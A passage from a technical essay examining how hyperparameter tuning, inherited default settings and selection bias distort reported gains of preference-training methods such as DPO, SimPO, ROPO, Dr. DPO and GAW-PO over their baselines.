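The first part, $m(d)$, is the method's average score on condition $d$ over all the settings in the search. The effect of the setting, $a(h)$, is how much better or worse $h$ is than the average setting, averaged over the conditions. The fit, $f(d,h)$, is the additional gain or loss from using $h$ on $d$. The noise, $e(d,h)$, comes from the choice of prompts, the judge and the training seed.

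In the invented example with two identical methods, the score on dataset X at a beta of 0.01 was 30. The method averaged 26.67 on X, and 0.01 was 0.67 points worse than the average beta over the three datasets, so

$$30 = 26.67 - 0.67 + 4.00.$$

The last 4.00 points are fit and noise together, which only repeated runs with new seeds and prompts can separate.

Users can most easily reproduce the effect of the setting, by copying the recommended values from the paper. To get the fit, they have to run their own search, which takes compute and a way to score the results. Nobody can reproduce the noise by following the paper's recipe, although someone who downloads the trained model keeps the benefit of a lucky seed.

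Under protocol A, where only the new method gets its best setting for each condition, its expected lead includes all four parts. The search tends to select settings with high $a$, $f$ and $e$ for the new method. The baseline's noise is zero on average, and so is its fit if its default has no particular connection to these datasets. The difference in $m$ reflects the choice of grid as well as the quality of the methods, because a wide grid with several bad settings lowers a method's average.

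Whether choosing hyperparameters for each dataset misleads depends on who will use the method. A company that trains a model on its own preference data will probably try several settings, so the relevant comparison for it is one where both methods are tuned on each dataset. The gain from this tuning is irrelevant to someone who will run a software library's default settings.

### Sensitivity as the gap between two ways of tuning

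*A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) measures how much a method relies on being tuned to each environment. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error in an environment such as a simulated robot. The paper defines a method's sensitivity as its average score when tuned separately for each environment, minus its average score at the best single setting across all environments. If we replace environments with datasets, this is the gain from choosing a setting for each dataset, which was 2.33 points in the invented example.

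Adkins and colleagues applied the measure to PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and to six variants that rescale some of the numbers PPO works with. They varied four hyperparameters over five values each, which gives 625 settings, and ran each setting 200 times in each of five simulated robot environments. Scores in one environment were orders of magnitude higher than in another, so they rescaled the scores in each environment, setting the 5th percentile of observed performance to 0 and the 95th to 1.

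None of the six variants clearly raised the tuned score while lowering the sensitivity. Three of them rescale the "advantage", an estimate of how much better an action is than the program's usual choice. All three raised both the tuned score and the sensitivity, and for two of them the sensitivity rose by more than the score. Since sensitivity is the tuned score minus the single-setting score, the single-setting score of those two variants must have fallen, which a table of tuned scores alone would not show. Those two variants are better for a user who tunes for each environment but worse for one who wants a single setting for everything.

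With 200 runs per setting, very little of the measured gap is noise. Preference-training papers usually have one run per setting, so the same calculation would also include selection bias. For example, with twelve equally good settings, four datasets and independent noise of one point per score, it would give an average sensitivity of 0.82 points when the true value is zero.

Adkins and colleagues note that the result depends on the choice of environments, the spacing of the grid and the method of rescaling. Adding easy environments in which every setting does well could make an algorithm look less sensitive. The measure also doesn't distinguish a method with one sensitive hyperparameter from a method with a dozen, so they also count how many hyperparameters a user has to tune for each environment to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. For some PPO variants, performance levelled off after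 three of the four hyperparameters were tuned, while for others it kept rising with each one.

### The DPO landscape study

Mahadik and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of this kind for preference training. They used DPO to train five open-weight Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion. They first ran SFT on each model with the same 1.9 million examples, then ran DPO for one pass over about 259,000 preference pairs from the Dolci-Instruct-DPO dataset.

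Every model was trained with the same nine core settings, which combine learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ with betas of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. For the Qwen3 models, Mahadik and colleagues added settings in promising areas, bringing the totals to 10, 10, 18, 15 and 17 from the smallest model to the largest. They repeated the nine core settings on a second preference dataset, UltraFeedback, with 60,000 training pairs. All of this took 11,849 H100 GPU-hours, 29% of them for evaluation.

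They scored the models on eleven benchmarks. Four use a judge model to assess chat quality: AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and an Elo rating, which converts win rates against a pool of other models into points. The other seven have fixed scoring rules and cover science questions (ARC-Challenge and GPQA), school mathematics (GSM8K), common sense (HellaSwag and PIQA), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and following exact instructions (IFEval). To combine the benchmarks, they expressed each score as standard deviations from the average across settings, then averaged these values.

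Two judges, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, separately scored the same chat answers. For models of 1.7B parameters and up, their rankings of the nine core settings correlated at 0.90 to 0.98. At 0.6B the correlation was −0.27, so the "best" setting for chat at that size depends on the judge. The judges may have disagreed because the answers from different settings were too similar to tell apart.

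For the 4B model, the best setting in a grid of four learning rates and four betas was about 295 Elo points above the worst and would win an estimated 84.5% of direct comparisons with it. DPO gained 176 points over the SFT model, a 73.3% win rate, so the choice of setting mattered more than whether to use DPO at all. The worst settings scored below the SFT model. If the 176-point gain is for the best setting, the worst setting was about 119 points below the SFT model and would win only about a third of comparisons against it.

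None of these sixteen settings is absurd, since the largest learning rate and the largest beta are each only eight times the smallest. Some of the 295 points must be noise, because Mahadik and colleagues used one training seed per setting and the figure is the gap between the highest and lowest of sixteen scores. But if all sixteen settings were equally good, the expected gap would be about 3.5 standard deviations of the noise, so for noise alone to explain 295 points, its standard deviation would have to be about 84 Elo points. An evenly matched comparison on 500 prompts, the number they used per opponent, has a standard error of roughly 16 points. Unless differences between seeds are very large, most of the spread comes from the settings.

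The best setting also depended on the kind of benchmark. For the 8B model, the best learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁷ for chat benchmarks and 4 × 10⁻⁶ for benchmarks with fixed scoring rules. Rankings of the settings were mostly similar across the chat benchmarks, with average correlations between 0.47 and 0.84 depending on model size, but hardly similar across the fixed-rule benchmarks, where the averages were between −0.10 and 0.27. A paper that picks a different setting for each benchmark may therefore report a set of scores that no single trained model can reach.

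### Transfer to other model sizes and datasets

Mahadik and colleagues use normalised regret to measure how much worse a reused setting scores than the best one. This is the gap between a setting's score and the best score, divided by the gap between the best and worst scores, so the best setting has a regret of 0 and the worst has a regret of 1.

They took the best core setting for each Qwen3 size, judged on all eleven benchmarks, and applied it to the other sizes. The 0.6B setting had no regret at 1.7B, but the 1.7B setting had a regret of 0.997 at 4B, almost the worst possible. The 0.6B setting had a regret of only 0.287 at 8B, so closeness in size did not reliably predict how well a setting transferred. Transfer also depended on direction, as the 4B setting had a regret of 0.784 at 14B, while the 14B setting had a regret of 0.251 at 4B.

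Settings did not transfer reliably between model families either. The correlation between rankings of the nine settings was 0.67 for the smallest Qwen3 and Llama models, but −0.67 for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3B and −0.40 for the two 8B models. Rankings can therefore reverse between families, but three pairs of models are too few to tell how often this happens.

The results for the two preference datasets were worse still for the larger models:

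| Model | Best on Dolci (learning rate, beta) | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci setting on UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback setting on Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
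| 14B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the 8B and 14B models, the best of the nine settings on one dataset was the worst on the other. In the four-part split, this means the gain from fitting the setting to the dataset is large, and a user who tunes on the right dataset would get most of it.

The size of the datasets may explain part of this result. One pass over Dolci takes about 2,031 weight updates, while one pass over UltraFeedback takes 469. Multiplying the number of updates by the best learning rate at 8B gives about 0.0020 for Dolci and 0.0019 for UltraFeedback. Training may work best with a similar total amount of change on both datasets, so that the smaller one needs larger steps. In that case, a user could predict part of the difference in settings from the size of the dataset, without a search. This wouldn't explain why the best beta also changed. The best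 UltraFeedback settings also use the highest learning rate in the grid, so the true optimum may be higher.

### What a user needs for the search

Tuning for each dataset needs a way to tell good settings from bad ones. The easiest measure to compute is the validation loss, which is the DPO loss on preference pairs held out of training, because it requires no judge or generated text.

Validation loss was a poor guide in the main grids. Choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.50 on the fixed-rule benchmarks, 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.53 on all eleven. For the 0.6B model, this method led to the worst setting for chat. Losses at different betas aren't directly comparable because beta appears in the loss formula. But comparing learning rates only within each beta didn't solve the problem, as the correlation between validation loss and the overall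 benchmark score still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes.

Validation loss did somewhat better in an earlier set of searches by Mahadik and colleagues. For each model size, a search program guided by the loss tried 20 settings, over a wider range of values and starting from differently trained SFT models. The setting with the lowest loss had an average regret of 0.16 on the fixed-rule benchmarks and 0.39 on chat. Validation loss may therefore help to avoid very bad settings in a wide search, but it is still a weak guide for choosing a good chat model.

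Short training runs on the target model worked better. After 600 updates, about 30% of a full run, the ranking of settings on all benchmarks correlated with the final ranking at 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63, from the smallest model to the largest. At 4B, the setting that led at this point was also the best at the end, while the setting inherited from the 1.7B model was nearly the worst. Running ten settings for 30% of the training takes as much compute as three full runs, plus the evaluations.

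The right stopping point varies. On UltraFeedback, after about 20% of training, the chat ranking for the 1.7B model had a correlation of only 0.08 with the final ranking, but after about 30% the correlation was 0.72. Mahadik and colleagues therefore recommend using early results to narrow down the candidates and don't propose a fixed stopping rule.

If researchers have enough compute for a grid search on their own method, they usually have enough for short DPO runs at a handful of settings. This makes it harder to defend an untuned DPO baseline by citing limited compute.

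### The cost of an inherited setting

Suppose a paper compares a new method with DPO on the 4B model and takes DPO's beta and learning rate from an earlier paper that used the 1.7B model. In the grid of Mahadik and colleagues, DPO would then score close to its worst on the 4B model. Even if the new method were just DPO under another name, tuned on the 4B model, it would win by nearly the whole gap between DPO's best and worst scores. With the setting from the 8B model, the baseline would have lost only 0.028 of that gap.

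Readers therefore can't correct such a table by subtracting a standard amount from the reported lead. Running the baseline at default settings can lower its score by almost nothing or by more than that lead, and finding out which requires a hyperparameter search on the target model and dataset.

The study doesn't measure how much performance DPO loses at its original default beta of 0.1, because none of the main grids includes a beta above 0.08. On Dolci, the best overall setting at every Qwen3 size used the grid's lowest beta, 0.01, which suggests that 0.1 would have been too high. On UltraFeedback, four of the five sizes did best at 0.04, the highest beta in the core grid, so 0.1 might do less harm there.

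A default can also be wrong because it comes from a different method. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, give a clear example. Other researchers had proposed variants of DPO that replace the KL divergence with another distance measure. Wu and colleagues compared five versions on Anthropic HH, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. They first ran each one at a beta of 0.1 and then with an adjusted beta. The scores are win rates in percent against the dataset's preferred answers:

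| Distance measure | Win rate at beta 0.1 | Win rate at adjusted beta | Adjusted beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL (standard DPO) | 54.36 | 55.40 | 0.15 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 54.36 | 54.75 | 0.05 |
| Alpha-divergence, α = 0.3 | 45.02 | 54.59 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Alpha-divergence, α = 0.5 | 44.06 | 56.60 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Alpha-divergence, α = 0.7 | 41.17 | 58.45 | 10⁻⁶ |

At a beta of 0.1, the last version is 13 points worse than standard DPO. After tuning, it is 3 points better, and the ranking of the three alpha-divergences reverses. The formula that converts probabilities into an implied reward changes with the distance measure, so the same beta produces very different training signals under different measures. A beta of 0.1 is near the best value for KL but 100,000 times too large for two of the others.

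Wu and colleagues conclude that the choice of distance measure matters little once beta is well chosen, whereas an earlier paper found real differences in accuracy. Selection bias could explain part of the final 3-point lead, but the 17-point change from tuning is too large to explain that way. In this case, giving every method the same hyperparameter value would have led researchers to reject the version with the highest tuned score, even though the comparison would have looked fair.

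### Why the best beta falls as the SFT model gets noisier

Wu and colleagues also studied how the best beta depends on the quality of the SFT model. They call low-quality answers in the training data "pointwise noise" and reversed preference labels "pairwise noise". In their experiments, only the SFT data contains pointwise noise, so the noise damages the reference model but not the preference pairs.

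Their argument starts from the problem behind DPO, which they write as maximising the expected reward $r$ while keeping the KL divergence from the reference model below a limit $\eta$. This limit is the radius within which training may look for a better model. Beta is the price of using up the limit, and the best price is the value that minimises

$$\beta\eta + \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

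If rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with mean $\bar r$ and variance $V$, the second term equals $\bar r + V/(2\beta)$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives $\eta = V/(2\beta^2)$, and therefore

$$\beta^* = \sqrt{\frac{V}{2\eta}}.$$

For other distributions this is an approximation that works best when $\eta$ is small. A larger radius goes with a smaller beta, and Wu and colleagues add that training needs a larger radius when the reference model is noisier, because that model is further from a good one. This claim about noise is plausible but doesn't follow from the formula, which has no term for noise. Noise in the SFT data could also change the variance $V$, and an increase in $V$ would raise the best beta.

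Two experiments support the conclusion. In one, GPT-2-large learned to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier providing the reward. When all the SFT data came from a version of the model without fine-tuning, a beta of 0.01 gave better results than 0.1. In the other, the best beta fell as more of the SFT answers in Anthropic HH were replaced with answers people had rejected.

The best beta depends on the quality of the SFT model, so tuning it can produce a real gain. A DPO baseline that keeps beta at 0.1 gets worse as the SFT data become noisier, both because it starts from a weaker model and because 0.1 is further from the best value. A paper that tunes only its own method at each noise level would show a lead that grows with the noise, and readers could mistake this for robustness.

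However, Wu and colleagues found that lowering beta did not fully make up for wrong labels. With 40% of the preference pairs flipped, DPO at a lower beta still did worse than DPO trained on the original labels. A method designed for flipped labels could therefore still improve on a tuned baseline.

### Settings that only an oracle could choose

Researchers who add artificial noise to a dataset know how much they added, but a user who has bought 50,000 preference labels doesn't know how many are wrong. If a paper recommends one beta for 10% flipped labels and another for 40%, the user can't tell which one to use.

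Researchers in domain generalisation have dealt with the same problem. They train a classifier on data from several domains, such as photographs and paintings, and test it on an unseen one, such as cartoons. By definition, they have no data from the test domain for choosing hyperparameters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, call it "oracle" selection when researchers choose them on the test domain anyway.

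They compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets, trying 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times. The table shows test accuracy in percent for ordinary training on the pooled data (ERM) and for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that support the same classifier in every domain. In Colored MNIST, a handwritten digit's colour helps predict its label, but the relationship changes between domains.

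| Data | How they chose the setting | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Validation data from the training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Colored MNIST | Oracle | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| Average of seven datasets | Validation data from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Average of seven datasets | Oracle | 68.9 | 69.2 |

On Colored MNIST, a paper that used the oracle for IRM but not for ERM would report that IRM leads by 18.2 points. The lead shrinks to 11.7 points when ERM also uses the oracle, and disappears when neither method uses it.

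Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings on one part of the test domain and measured accuracy on another, so those 11.7 points reflect better IRM models, not selection noise. But finding those models required data from the test domain. Scoring on new prompts would expose a lucky choice, but not this kind of advantage.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow oracle results, which can show that a good setting exists and that a better selection rule is worth looking for. They ask researchers to label these results clearly, limit access to the test domain, and never compare the results with baselines tuned without an oracle. They also argue that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters is incomplete, and that its inventors are responsible for supplying one.

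Oracle selection can take less obvious forms than tuning on the test data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) discusses methods that aim to work well for every group in a population without knowing who belongs to which group. Researchers often tune these methods for accuracy on the worst-off group, which requires group labels. The paper counts this as oracle selection, at least for methods whose developers claim that no group information is needed. By the same reasoning, if a preference-training method supposedly works without knowing the share of flipped labels, its developers shouldn't use that share to set a hyperparameter.

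Even researchers usually don't know the true share of wrong labels. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) defines the noise rate $\epsilon$ as the probability that a label in a clean dataset has been reversed. It cites an estimate that 25 to 30% of the labels in Anthropic HH are already wrong, and for this reason uses cleaner data in its own experiments. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, flipping a random 20% of all pairs corrects some errors and creates others, and the true share becomes $0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.2 = 0.35$. A setting recommended for "20% noise" on this dataset may therefore be a setting for 35%. Flipping 40% raises the true share to 0.45, close to the 0.5 expected from random labels.

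None of this rules out tuning on noisy data. A user can try several betas and compare the results without knowing the noise rate, provided the comparison itself is informative enough. Suppose the only validation data are preference pairs with a share $w$ of wrong labels, and the errors are random. A model that ranks a proportion $A$ of pairs correctly will agree with the labels at a rate of

$$A(1-w) + (1-A)w = w + (1-2w)A.$$

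As long as the share of wrong labels $w$ is below one half, the better model still has the higher expected score, but score differences are multiplied by $1-2w$. With 40% wrong labels, a real difference of five points appears as one point, and the user needs about 25 times as many pairs to detect it. A judge model trained without the noisy labels, or a set of carefully checked pairs, avoids this loss. Papers that use clean test labels to choose the setting for each noise level assume that users have one of these.

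## What preference-learning papers tuned and reported

To judge how much of a reported gain comes from tuning, a reader needs to know which methods the researchers tuned, whether they tuned them separately for each data condition, how many settings they tried, which data they used to choose among them, and how much of this they disclosed. Most of this information is in appendices, and researchers often don't report which data they used to choose the settings.

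### How an untuned first guess became the default

Rafailov and colleagues barely tuned beta, so any loss from poor tuning affected DPO, then the new method. Under protocol A, by contrast, only the new method gets its best settings. Other researchers then used Rafailov and colleagues' values, 0.1 for dialogue and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts, when they ran DPO as a baseline. Wu and colleagues used both values for their own method, Dr. DPO, and for the DPO baseline. Two years later, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, again ran DPO with beta at 0.1.

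Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, did run a search, and they report that their best values agree with the original ones. This is fair confirmation for the learning rate, since they tried five values from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$ came out best. The result for beta is weaker evidence because they tried only 0.1 and 0.5, so they could not have found a better value below 0.1.

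### SimPO: every method tuned, with searches of different sizes

Meng and colleagues warn that the importance of careful tuning "may have been underestimated in prior research", which would have left baselines too weak. They describe a thorough search for every method they compare and report each baseline's best performance, so they follow protocol B. After preliminary experiments with three batch sizes and one to three passes through the data, they fixed a batch size of 128 pairs and a single pass for all methods. They then searched four learning rates per method, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, along with the hyperparameters in each method's own loss.

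They list ranges rather than individual runs, so the numbers of settings in the table assume that they combined every learning rate with every other value. The table also shows the average length-controlled win rate over the four data conditions. The methods other than DPO, R-DPO and SimPO are further loss functions for preference training.

| Method | Values of its own hyperparameters | Settings, if fully crossed | Average win rate (%) |
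|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 3 | 12 | 18.3 |
| SLiC-HF | 4 × 4 | 64 | 18.6 |
| ORPO | 4 | 16 | 20.0 |
| RRHF | 4 | 16 | 20.1 |
| IPO | 4 | 16 | 20.5 |
| KTO | 3 | 12 | 21.2 |
| DPO | 3 | 12 | 25.1 |
| R-DPO | 3 × 4 | 48 | 25.9 |
| SimPO | 2 × 6 | 48 | 30.1 |

A larger search doesn't guarantee a high score. SLiC-HF has the most settings and nearly the lowest average, while DPO has 12 settings and beats the seven other baselines in 25 of 28 comparisons. The three exceptions are all comparisons with R-DPO. Meng and colleagues note that many variants of DPO show no advantage over the standard version. This would be expected if earlier papers had compared those variants with a poorly tuned DPO, although different models and benchmarks could also explain it.

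SimPO's search was four times the size of DPO's. If all settings of a method were equally good, the best of 48 scores would on average exceed the best of 12 by 0.60 standard deviations of the noise. Using the earlier rough estimate of 1.4 points of noise per score, that is about 0.8 points, or 0.6 if the scores have a correlation of 0.5. R-DPO's average lead over DPO is 0.75 points, so luck in a larger search could account for all of it. SimPO's average lead is 5.0 points, and luck could account for only a small part of that.

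R-DPO supports the same conclusion, since it had as many settings as SimPO and still trails it by 4.2 points on average. But the number of settings doesn't show whether the range searched includes a method's best value. R-DPO's extra settings vary the strength of a length penalty, and its learning rates and betas are the same as DPO's. If the best learning rate for DPO is above 10⁻⁶, the searches for both baselines missed it. Mahadik and colleagues got their best DPO results on UltraFeedback, the dataset behind SimPO's two Base conditions, at 4 × 10⁻⁶ for all five Qwen3 sizes. They used other models and a broader set of benchmarks, so their result is a reason to test higher rates but doesn't prove that the DPO baseline was weak. Later re-comparisons with wider searches test this directly.

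### SimPO's four settings

For SimPO itself, Meng and colleagues used a different setting in every condition:

| Condition | Beta | Gamma | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Each of the four learning rates appears once. In three of the conditions, gamma or the learning rate is at the end of its search range, so a wider search might have improved SimPO as well. The paper generally advises setting gamma between 0.5 and 1.5, but the two Mistral columns used 1.6 and 0.3, so someone who follows the advice will not reproduce those results exactly.

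In one of the paper's experiments, setting gamma to zero lowered SimPO's win rate from 21.5% to 16.8% on Mistral-Base and from 32.1% to 30.9% on Mistral-Instruct. Its lead over DPO shrank from 6.4 points to 1.7 on Mistral-Base and from 5.3 to 4.1 on Mistral-Instruct. Nearly three quarters of the lead on Mistral-Base therefore depends on gamma, a margin that the user has to choose.

Meng and colleagues don't mention searching again over beta and the learning rate after removing gamma, so the version without gamma may have done worse than it could have. The same is true of the version without length normalisation, which scored 11.9% and 19.1%, well below DPO. Still, this large drop suggests that much of SimPO's performance comes from dividing by answer length, which involves no tuning.

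The researchers don't identify the data they used to choose the settings, either in the description of the experiments or in the appendix on implementation. If they used AlpacaEval 2 scores, every tuned score in the table contains some selection bias. The appendix gives the chosen values only for SimPO, so readers can't check whether DPO's best setting was at an end of the range they searched.

The listed ranges also leave out some values the researchers tried. According to a footnote, a beta of 10 worked better in some conditions, such as Llama-3-Instruct. That is outside the listed ranges for both SimPO and DPO, but the main table's SimPO result for Llama-3-Instruct uses a beta of 2.5.

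Some tuned models got worse at mathematics, which chat scores don't show. On GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, Llama-3-Instruct scored 68.7% before preference training, 49.8% after DPO and 50.7% after SimPO. Meng and colleagues suggest the training hyperparameters as one possible cause. This is plausible because Mahadik and colleagues found a tenfold difference between the best learning rates for chat and for fixed-rule benchmarks.

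### ROPO: one setting for every noise level

Researchers studying noisy preference labels must also choose whether to tune once on the original data or again at each noise level. Liang and colleagues tuned their own method once on the original data, but partly retuned the baselines at each noise level.

ROPO alternates between training the model and discarding the pairs with the highest loss, which are the likeliest to have wrong labels. It also generates new answers to the discarded prompts. With $\Delta$ again standing for the gap $g_w - g_l$ in the DPO loss, the ROPO loss for one pair is

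$$\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\Big[-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta) + \alpha\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets is the DPO loss, which grows without limit as the model scores the rejected response further above the chosen one. The second term never exceeds $\alpha$, and its gradient shrinks when that gap becomes extreme, so a flipped label has less influence on training. The new hyperparameters are $\alpha$ and the share of pairs to discard, each with three candidate values.

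Liang and colleagues searched these hyperparameters, along with beta and the learning rate, on data without artificial noise, and kept the chosen values when they flipped 20% or 40% of the labels. They did the same for two of the baselines, DPO and IPO. The other two baselines, rDPO and cDPO, are variants of DPO that use label smoothing, treating each label as wrong with some probability $\varepsilon$. For these, they searched $\varepsilon$ separately for every dataset and noise level, apparently over 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

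This asymmetry favours the baselines. According to the same paper's analysis, rDPO tolerates noise only when $\varepsilon$ equals the true share of flipped labels, which a user normally doesn't know. ROPO still did better without this advantage. With Mistral-7B and 40% flipped labels, its win rate on Reddit summaries was 75.8%, compared with 52.6% for rDPO and 49.6% for DPO.

DPO also had a favourable stopping point in some of the paper's main results, judging by a separate table of scores after each pass through the Reddit data. With 20% flipped labels, DPO on Mistral-7B scored 56.8% after one pass and 48.6% after three, and the main table contains the 56.8%. For ROPO, the main table contains the score after three passes, 77.8%, up from 68.8% after one. With Llama-2-7B and 40% flipped labels, DPO's entry is its score after two passes, 35.2%, rather than the 33.6% it had after three. ROPO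 trained for longer than DPO in these cases, and the appendix on hyperparameters gives no rule for choosing the number of passes.

ROPO did have the advantage of a larger search, with 90 settings if every combination of values was tried, compared with 10 for DPO. Luck in the larger search could add a point or two to ROPO's results, far less than the gaps on Reddit summaries.

Those gaps only partly reflect robustness to wrong labels. With Mistral-7B, ROPO led DPO by 16.0 points before Liang and colleagues flipped any labels, and by 26.2 points after they flipped 40%. They conclude that the original datasets already contain many wrong labels. But ROPO also trains on newly generated answers, which could help even if every label were correct. An experiment on UltraFeedback supports this second explanation. On the original labels, ROPO scored 89.4% without the new answers, below DPO's 90.6%,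 and 91.1% with them. At 40% noise, ROPO still beat DPO without the new answers, 88.1% to 82.7%.

That DPO score of 90.6% comes from Zephyr-7B-β, a model that other researchers had trained and published. ROPO beats it by 0.46 points, which is less than the standard error of about one point for a win rate near 90% on 805 prompts. Because other researchers trained Zephyr, a different training recipe could account for part of DPO's apparent 4.4-point drop at 20% noise.

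The formula that Liang and colleagues print for the cDPO baseline also appears to be wrong. It gives the reversed preference a weight of $1-\varepsilon$ and the labelled preference a weight of $\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ is below one half, this would train the model towards the rejected answers. It is probably a typing error, but cDPO also scored 76.3% on UltraFeedback with Mistral-7B and the original labels, against 87.0% for rDPO. If the code contained the same mistake, no value of $\varepsilon$ below one half could have fixed the baseline.

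### Dr. DPO: a new hyperparameter with a recommended default

Dr. DPO deals with flipped labels by giving less weight to pairs with a high DPO loss. If $\ell$ is the DPO loss of one pair and the bar denotes an average over pairs, its training loss is

$$-\beta' \log \overline{e^{-\ell/\beta'}}.$$

The new hyperparameter $\beta'$ controls how strongly the method downweights high-loss pairs, because each pair's weight in the gradient is proportional to $e^{-\ell/\beta'}$. For two pairs with losses of 0.1 and 1.0, a $\beta'$ of 0.1 gives weights of about 2.0 and 0.0 (scaled to average 1), so the second pair has almost no effect on training. At a $\beta'$ of 1, the weights are 1.42 and 0.58. As $\beta'$ becomes very large, both approach 1 and the method becomes ordinary DPO.

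Wu and colleagues found that the best $\beta'$ falls as the share of flipped labels rises, but they recommend 1.0 for every noise level, which users can apply without knowing the noise rate. For the Reddit experiments, they state that they chose 1.0 "without extensive tuning" and kept beta and the learning rate the same for both methods. For the main experiment, on Anthropic HH, they fix beta at 0.1 but don't report $\beta'$ or the label-smoothing values for cDPO and rDPO. A later remark about results at the default suggests that $\beta'$ was 1.0 there too.

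On the original HH labels, Dr. DPO had a win rate of 56.67% and DPO had 54.36%, a lead of 2.3 points. With the adjusted beta of 0.15, DPO scored 55.40%, which reduces the lead to 1.3 points. With 40% of the labels flipped, Dr. DPO led by 12.7 points, and a similar gain of about one point for DPO would not remove that lead. Wu and colleagues also varied beta for both methods at several noise levels and found Dr. DPO ahead throughout, although they measured how often the models ranked answer pairs correctly, not win rates.

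Dr. DPO's win rate rose from 56.67% on the original labels to 61.65% when 40% of them were flipped, while its accuracy at ranking pairs fell from 66.2% to 58.8%. At an evaluation temperature of 0.7, the win rate also rose, from 53.6% to 56.7%. Since wrong labels should not make a model better, either differences between training runs can move the win rate by several points, or noisy training happens to encourage something that raises the win rate. In both cases, a lead of one or two points on the original labels is weak evidence that a method is better.

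For the Reddit summaries, Wu and colleagues published results at five temperatures:

| Temperature | 0.0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO win rate (%) | 45.1 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 39.5 | 21.3 |
| Dr. DPO win rate (%) | 62.4 | 67.3 | 71.3 | 63.9 | 27.8 |
| Lead (points) | 17.3 | 20.6 | 24.6 | 24.4 | 6.5 |

Dr. DPO wins at every temperature, but its lead varies almost fourfold. If the paper had reported only one temperature, readers would not have known whether it was typical or favourable.

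### GAW-PO: baselines at shared values

GAW-PO, a 2026 variant of DPO, is based on the observation that a rejected answer usually contains many good tokens. DPO lowers the probability of the whole answer, including correct facts and intermediate steps. For each rejected token, Dutulescu and colleagues compare the parameter update that would make it more probable with the updates that favour preferred answers. If they align closely, penalising the token would probably damage useful behaviour, so it gets a smaller weight in the loss.

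The formula scales each answer's alignment scores to lie between −1 and 1 and passes them through $\sigma$, so the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73. They averaged 0.489 in the experiments. GAW-PO therefore roughly halves the total penalty on rejected answers compared with DPO at the same beta, and also distributes it differently.

All methods started from the same seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model and trained on about 209,000 pairs from the Dolci dataset. GAW-PO averaged 41.99 on eleven benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. The reported gains are 0.97 points over DPO, which averaged 41.02, and 0.65 points over the best baseline, TIS-DPO, which averaged 41.34.

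For the baselines, the researchers took method-specific values from the original papers or code and a shared learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ from the OLMo 3 recipe. SimPO "did not learn" at its published learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so they raised it to the shared value. They also simplified AAO, which normally learns two thresholds during training, by fixing both in advance. Their appendix lists these changes, which is more than many papers disclose about their baselines.

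GAW-PO used a beta of 0.1, like DPO, but a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, five times that of most baselines. Dutulescu and colleagues don't explain the higher learning rate or describe a search that led to it. The main table compares methods that differ in both loss and learning rate, so it can't show which of the two produced the 0.97 points.

In a second experiment, the researchers ran DPO and GAW-PO at seven betas from 0.2 down to 0.002, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for both. They describe the two methods as behaving similarly at the larger betas, and the difference became pronounced only at 0.01. This suggests that a good part of GAW-PO's lead in the main table, which used a beta of 0.1, comes from its learning rate.

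DPO did best at a beta near 0.02 and collapsed at the smallest betas, whereas GAW-PO kept improving. The researchers also tested two control methods at a beta of 0.002. One gave every rejected token the same weight, 0.489, and the other gave each token a random weight between 0 and 1.

| Method | Beta | Learning rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 41.02 |
| GAW-PO | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | 41.99 |
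| GAW-PO | 0.002 | 10⁻⁵ | 47.82 |
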